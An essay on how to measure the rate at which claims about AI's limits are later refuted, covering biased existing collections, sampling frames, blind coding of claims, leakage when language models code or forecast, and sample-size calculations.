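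A mathematician who lists a conjecture as open isn't claiming that a machine cannot prove it, and most of these problems are older than any serious attempt to prove theorems by machine. A solution refutes a limit claim only if somebody made one, for instance by saying that AI would never prove a theorem that mathematicians cared about.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Put side by side, the sets give very different answers:

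| Set | Items | Time allowed | Refuted, done or solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks's AI and robot claims | 18 | 9 years so far | 1 or 2 |
| 2016 survey, tasks thought unlikely | 24 | 6½ years | 6 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | 11 | Less than a year | 7 |
| Benchmark forecasts | 4 | 3 years | 4 |
| Marcus–Brundage bet | 1 | 3 years | Still running |
| Most-discussed mathematical problems | 100 | 6 months | 32 |
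| OpenAI's mathematical problems | about 4,000 | About 3 hours of computing for a typical result | about 234 |

Adding these samples together doesn't produce a meaningful refutation rate, because the total depends mostly on the largest sets, which contain no claims about AI's limits. If we leave out the bet and OpenAI's problems and count one refutation for Brooks, the total is 50 out of 157, or 32%. Including OpenAI's problems lowers it to 7%.

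Brooks's claim about taxis, a downward trend on a graph and a conjecture about prime numbers are also different kinds of unit. The people who chose them had different aims, too. Brooks looked for dates he could defend, while the prize organisers looked for tasks that models were failing.

Within a fixed set, more claims are refuted as time passes. Across these sets the relation is almost the reverse, since Brooks's claims have had the most time and have failed least. Many of his claims are about robots and vehicles, whereas the sets whose claims failed quickly are about text and mathematics. The dates each set covers also matter, because six months of 2026 brought more progress in mathematics than the previous thirty years. Many of Brooks's claims also have years left to run, so censoring lowers his failure rate.

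Comparisons within a single set are safer, because the items share a starting date and a scorer. By February 2023, AI had done none of the three physical tasks in the 2016 survey, one of the seven that involved winning games, and nine of the other 22, which are mostly about language, sound, images and reasoning. Three physical tasks are very few, but Brooks's claims show the same split. AI has not refuted any of his claims about robots in homes, and the claim it has most plausibly refuted is about cars, on which companies have spent many billions of dollars.

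## How an unbiased sample of limit claims could be assembled

Brooks, the prize organisers and the survey teams all chose their own items, so even their complete sets don't show how often limit claims in general fail. To find out, someone would have to list the places where people make such claims and sample claims from them without regard to how the claims turned out. Nobody seems to have done this, but two existing collections do part of it.

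### Two large collections

The best-known database of AI forecasts, from 2012, contains 257 predictions made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered them from the literature for the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive.

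Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance. If someone had predicted an AI slightly below or above human level, he used that date unchanged. He had to judge whether phrases such as "during this century" described a range or a deadline. Experts had made 62 of the forecasts and other people 33. In both groups, more than a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away.

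Armstrong and Sotala's analysis leaves out most limit claims. They sort predictions into four types and set aside "issues and metastatements", the type that includes claims that AI is impossible, for later papers. Fifteen of the 95 forecasts in the analysis had already failed, all because human-level AI had not arrived by the predicted dates.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a later edition of the same data (the Singularity Institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). The editors removed duplicates, survey summaries, repeat forecasts by one person within ten years and entries collected in a biased way. They added a few forecasts, for a total of 65. They also replaced Armstrong's single date with two, a year by which the speaker thought AI more likely than not and a year by which the speaker thought it less likely than not. "AI will not be here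 by 2080" fits the second column, so this version can record dated limit claims, but only about human-level AI.

Neither version is a random sample. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created, so MIRI's contractors could easily find them. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers who knew different people would have found rather different forecasts.

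Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) began *LLLMs*, their survey of research on the limitations of language models, by collecting about 246,000 papers from leading conferences and four sections of a preprint server, dated January 2022 to March 2025. They kept the 64,110 whose title or abstract contained at least one of 90 keywords about language models. A language model, Llama 3.1, then rated how much each abstract discussed limitations on a scale from 0 to 5. The survey covers the 14,648 papers that scored 3 or more.

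To check the ratings, four people rated 445 of the abstracts. Kostikova and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose two coders agree on 90% of claims, and each calls 80% of them scorable. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. On a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, the human raters reached 0.62 at first and 0.75 after discussing their guidelines. The model's agreement with them was 0.74.

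That is good, but the check has gaps. One student rated 195 of the 445 abstracts without a second rater. All 445 had already passed the keyword filter, so the check doesn't measure how many relevant papers the keywords missed. Because the method uses only titles and abstracts, it also misses claims made in passing in introductions.

The survey doesn't give a refutation rate either. Many of its papers are about biased answers, security holes or the cost of training, and few say that AI cannot do some task. Kostikova and colleagues didn't check whether later models had overcome the limitations, and they say their trends mainly show shifts in research attention. The forecasts in the other collection nearly all depend on a single event, the arrival of human-level AI.

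### A frame that ignores outcomes

A better study first needs a sampling frame, the full list from which researchers draw the sample. It could be every article in three named newspapers in 1965, 1985, 2005 and 2020, or every paper at a named conference in those years. AI systems have had more time to refute claims from the older years, and the recent years show whether newer claims are faring differently.

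The list should come from a complete archive rather than a search engine, because search engines rank old pages partly by what became important later, even with a date filter. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. Pages about the city's virology institute ranked high, although the institute only became internationally famous with the pandemic. A search for old articles about computers and Go might likewise favour the ones that AlphaGo later proved wrong.

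Restricting the sample to claims whose outcome is known would also bias it. Paleka and colleagues found this error in a set of forecasting questions that had all been settled by January 2024. One question was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. By 2024 it could only have been settled as yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions had been settled early in this way. The same restriction would bias a sample of limit claims far more, because the only undated claims in it would be those already refuted.

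Once researchers have fixed the sampling frame, a computer picks articles at random and people read them in full. Searching for words such as "never" and "cannot" takes less work but misses phrases like "a long way from". A filter is acceptable if the researchers also read a random sample of the articles it rejects. If a filter rejects 18,000 articles and three in a random sample of 300 contain a limit claim, the filter has probably missed about 180 articles with claims, because each sampled article stands for 60 rejected ones. The researchers can then give each of those three articles a weight of 60 in the analysis.

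### Coding a claim from 1960

*Man-Computer Symbiosis*, a 1960 paper by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, reports an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. A study that sampled claims at random from every 1960 article in the journal that published the paper could have drawn this one. Nobody drew it that way, so its outcome can't be used to estimate the refutation rate.

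Coders first copy out the claim with the text around it. The context matters here because Licklider goes on to say that the estimate leaves five years to develop close cooperation between people and computers and 15 years to use it, and that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He therefore thought machines might manage alone as early as 1975. The study group gave the 1980 date, but a coder who copied only one sentence might well attribute it to Licklider.

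Two coders who don't know how things turned out then fill in the same form separately:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who makes the claim | An Air Force study group, as Licklider reports it |
| Task | "Much thinking or problem solving of military significance" |
| System | Machines alone, of any design |
| Date | Not before 1980 |
| Hedging | An estimate, with no probability |
| What would refute it | Before 1980, machines in regular service solve several kinds of military problem that officers or analysts would otherwise have to think through, with nobody supervising each solution |

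The last row takes the most judgement because "much" has no exact meaning. The coders have read it here as "several kinds of problem". They have to decide this before anyone looks up the history of military computing, or they may set the threshold just above or just below what machines achieved. If they can't agree on a reasonable reading, they mark the claim unscorable.

Other people judge the outcome. They see the criterion and the date but not the author's name, because a famous name can influence the verdict. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a judge who can't avoid knowing the author should imagine the prediction came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, and should reach the same judgement.

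For the 1960 claim, the judges would find histories such as Daniel Crevier's, which Muehlhauser quotes. Crevier writes that the techniques of the 1960s and early 1970s were useful only for carefully simplified problems in restricted areas. The judges would also have to consider cases such as HASP, a program that interpreted sonar signals for the American military in the 1970s. One program for one job does not meet the criterion, so the claim held. A judge who thought "much" was too vague could still reasonably call the claim unscorable.

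The sentence is also a forecast, a poor one, that machines would manage such work from about 1980. The two date columns in AI Impacts' dataset would separate these readings. In a study of limit claims, only the "not before" reading counts.

The final report should give the agreement between coders and between judges, and say how many claims were refuted, held until their date, are still open, or can't be scored. Readers can use those numbers to work out worst-case bounds. The researchers should also publish the claims without their own verdicts. Armstrong did something similar in *AI timeline prediction data*, where he released a copy of the database without his date estimates, encouraged readers to produce their own, and asked them to settle their criteria in advance.

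Even careful judges will leave some claims unresolved. When Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers assess Kurzweil's predictions, the volunteers could not classify the statement in 11% of their judgements, even though the predictions were about a particular year and Kurzweil liked to be specific.

### Coders who already know the outcome

Coders who don't know the outcome are easy to find for claims about what military computers could do in 1979, but much harder to find for claims about chess, because nearly everyone knows that computers play it well. Hindsight bias makes such knowledge difficult to set aside. One remedy is to replace the task with a neutral label while coders record the date, scope and hedging. Coders can do this for "No machine will ever [task] as well as a master" without knowing whether the task is chess or surgery. Different people should write the refutation criterion,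 because that requires seeing the task.

Language models could classify thousands of claims cheaply, but they too have been exposed to the outcomes in training. Researchers who test models as forecasters face the same problem, which they call leakage, when they ask a model to "predict" events that its training data already describe.

Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date only partly removes the effect of that knowledge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models and 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. Some questions had been settled before any of the models' training data ended, and the rest afterwards. The models did much better on the earlier questions, and telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48% of the difference in accuracy. Reading the models' written reasoning would not have exposed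 the problem, because about 98% of it didn't mention later events. The instruction worked worst on politics, where it closed only a third of the gap, perhaps because the press covers elections so heavily. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) is less critical of such instructions, reporting both potential and limitations.

Some of the remaining 52% may not be leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that models have more information about the period just before their training data end, so they should do better on questions close to that date even without having seen the answers. Four of five leading models failed the usual before-and-after check on questions that were all settled after their training data ended.

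Li and colleagues have better evidence of leaked answers. On questions settled in late 2024, a model whose data covered that period had an average squared error of 0.136, against 0.204 for a model whose data stopped in September. The two were about equally good on later questions. But the first model's data also included several more months of ordinary news, which would have helped it even without leaked answers.

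Zhang and Stadie also show why a little leakage matters a great deal. Let h be the forecast a model would honestly make, Y the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and w the strength of the pull towards the leaked answer. The model's forecast is then

P = (1 − w)h + wY.

Its error is (1 − w)(h − Y), so its squared error shrinks by the fraction

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w).

With w = 0.5, the leak reduces squared error by 75%. For an event that happened, a model that would have given 40% without the leak gives 70% instead, and its squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09.

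A coder doesn't forecast, so these figures don't apply directly to coding. But a model used as a coder may treat a vague sentence as a definite claim because its training data shows that a machine later did the task. Nobody has measured how often this happens. In Zhang and Stadie's analysis, leakage is worst for outcomes that surprised people and that the training data covered well. Famous refuted limit claims meet both conditions, so a model would probably be least reliable on the claims that already dominate the remembered record.

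Researchers could test for the problem with pairs of invented claims that are identical except for the task, using one task that AI has mastered and one that it hasn't. If a model rates "Computers will probably not master surgery soon" as more hedged than "Computers will probably not master chess soon", its ratings are influenced by what AI has achieved, which they should not be.

Another possibility is to check codings with a model that has never seen the outcome. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built chat models for each year from 1999 to 2024, using only text they believed to have been available by that year. None of these models could name a president elected after its cutoff. But they are weak, winning only 13% to 17% of head-to-head comparisons against a small ordinary chat model trained on about 31 times as much text.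 Such a model could perhaps help check codings of claims about Go from 2010, six years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but even the 1999 model is too recent for claims about chess.

Besides leakage, annotation errors are a reason for caution. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compares annotations by 18 models on 37 tasks and puts the risk of drawing a wrong statistical conclusion at 31% to 50% if researchers don't correct for the models' errors. The risk was no lower on tasks where human annotators agreed with one another, and 100 human annotations were better at avoiding false positives than 100,000 by models. A kappa of 0.74 is therefore not enough to justify leaving all the coding to a model. The safest approach is to have a model find passages that might contain a limit claim, and have people code them and read a random sample of the passages it rejected.

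### How many claims are enough

For a refutation rate near 50%, which needs the largest sample, the number of independent claims required for a margin of error e at the usual 95% confidence level is

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / e².

A margin of error of five percentage points requires a sample of 385 claims. If one article in 50 contains a limit claim, researchers have to read about 19,000 articles to find that many.

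Claims are often not independent, however, as Marcus's prompts showed. Suppose the 385 claims fall into 77 groups of five, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The same correction then gives an effective sample size of

385 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) = 385 / 3 ≈ 128.

The margin of error grows to almost nine points, and getting back to five would take 1,155 claims.

This correction is unnecessary if researchers draw each claim separately from a complete list and only want to know what share of that list has been refuted. In that case 385 claims are enough, even if the same system refuted many of them. The correction matters if they draw whole articles or newspaper issues and keep every claim in them, because claims published together tend to be alike. It also matters if they use the rate to judge a new claim, because many refutations may reflect a single advance.

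Adding more claims of the same kind helps little. With a correlation of 0.5, a group of five is equivalent to 1.7 independent claims, a group of 50 to 1.96, and no group to more than two. Researchers who want to generalise should therefore sample more tasks and decades. They should also record which system refuted each claim, so that others can group the claims and recalculate the margin.

### Claims that never reach print

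Even a perfect sample of newspaper articles would include only the claims that newspapers printed. AI Impacts compared public forecasts of human-level AI with surveys of similar people and found that the survey dates were about a decade later. The comparison is rough. The gap was 11 years for AI researchers and 23 in a survey with a broader mix of people, but researchers working specifically on general AI gave dates two years earlier in interviews than in their public statements. The overall pattern suggests that people who expect AI soon are more inclined to say so in public. Most AI scientists in the 1950s and 1960s published nothing about how fast the field would move, and Muehlhauser raises the possibility that the doubters among them saw less reason to write than the optimists did.

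Published sources may omit many quiet limit claims of the form "not for a long time yet". A survey can recover some of them by putting the same question to everyone in a random sample of researchers. In 1972 a survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of a human adult, and 42% said it would take more than 50 years. About 28 people thus in effect predicted that computers would not reach that level by 2022. They were right, but hardly anyone quotes them. Their answers all depend on the same event, though, so for judging other limit claims they count as little more than one case.

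Surveys collect opinions that respondents might never have volunteered, so they complement a sample of published claims but can't replace it.

### Counting claims or counting readers

Researchers also have to decide whether a remark in a trade journal counts as much as a front-page interview. Suppose a sample contains ten limit claims. Nine had 1,000 readers each, and AI systems have refuted two of them. The tenth had 100,000 readers, and AI systems have refuted it too. Counting each claim once gives a refutation rate of 30%. Weighting each claim by its number of readers gives 102,000 / 109,000, or 94%.

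Both rates are correct, but the unweighted rate describes the people who make limit claims, while the weighted rate describes what their readers encountered. The weights must come from the time of publication, for instance from a newspaper's circulation that year, because weighting by present-day fame would bring back the selection effect that the random draw was meant to remove. Armstrong and colleagues studied five predictions in detail, including Dreyfus's and Searle's. They chose these for their fame, so the five are useful for learning how to read predictions but not for estimating a rate.

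### Whether there is a population to sample

A sceptic can object that careful sampling is pointless because limit claims have no natural population. It is often unclear where one claim ends and another begins. If a critic writes that no computer will ever understand riddles, jokes or poems, that could count as one claim or three. Anyone can also produce endless new claims by saying that no program will ever solve a puzzle with a thousand blocks, then a thousand and one, and so on. The refutation rate for "all limit claims" could therefore be almost anything, depending on how people count.

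This is right about "all limit claims", but not about smaller sets with a stated frame and counting rule. The limit claims in three newspapers in 1985, with one claim per task named, form a definite set, and two teams that followed the same rules should get similar rates. A study can report several such rates side by side:

| Population | Question its refutation rate answers |
|---|---|
| Claims in named newspapers, each counted once | How often do limit claims in the press fail? |
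| The same claims, weighted by circulation at the time | How often did a claim that readers saw fail? |
| Claims in papers at a named conference | How often do researchers' published limit claims fail? |
| Survey answers from a random sample of researchers | How often do researchers' unpublished expectations fail? |

Refutation rates may turn out to be similar across populations, in which case the choice of population hardly matters. AI Impacts removed about a third of the entries from the forecast database, and the median forecast, by Armstrong's way of reading the dates, stayed at 2030, which is mildly encouraging. The mean moved from 2040 to 2046 because a few very distant dates affect it strongly. A refutation rate might be less stable than a median, particularly if researchers and columnists make claims about different tasks.

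If the rates differ widely between populations, anyone who argues from past failures has to say which population a new claim belongs to. This can be difficult, because a claim in a roboticist's newspaper column belongs to at least two. Researchers should name their populations and counting rules before they code any claims. Otherwise they could try several and report only the one that gave the rate they hoped for.
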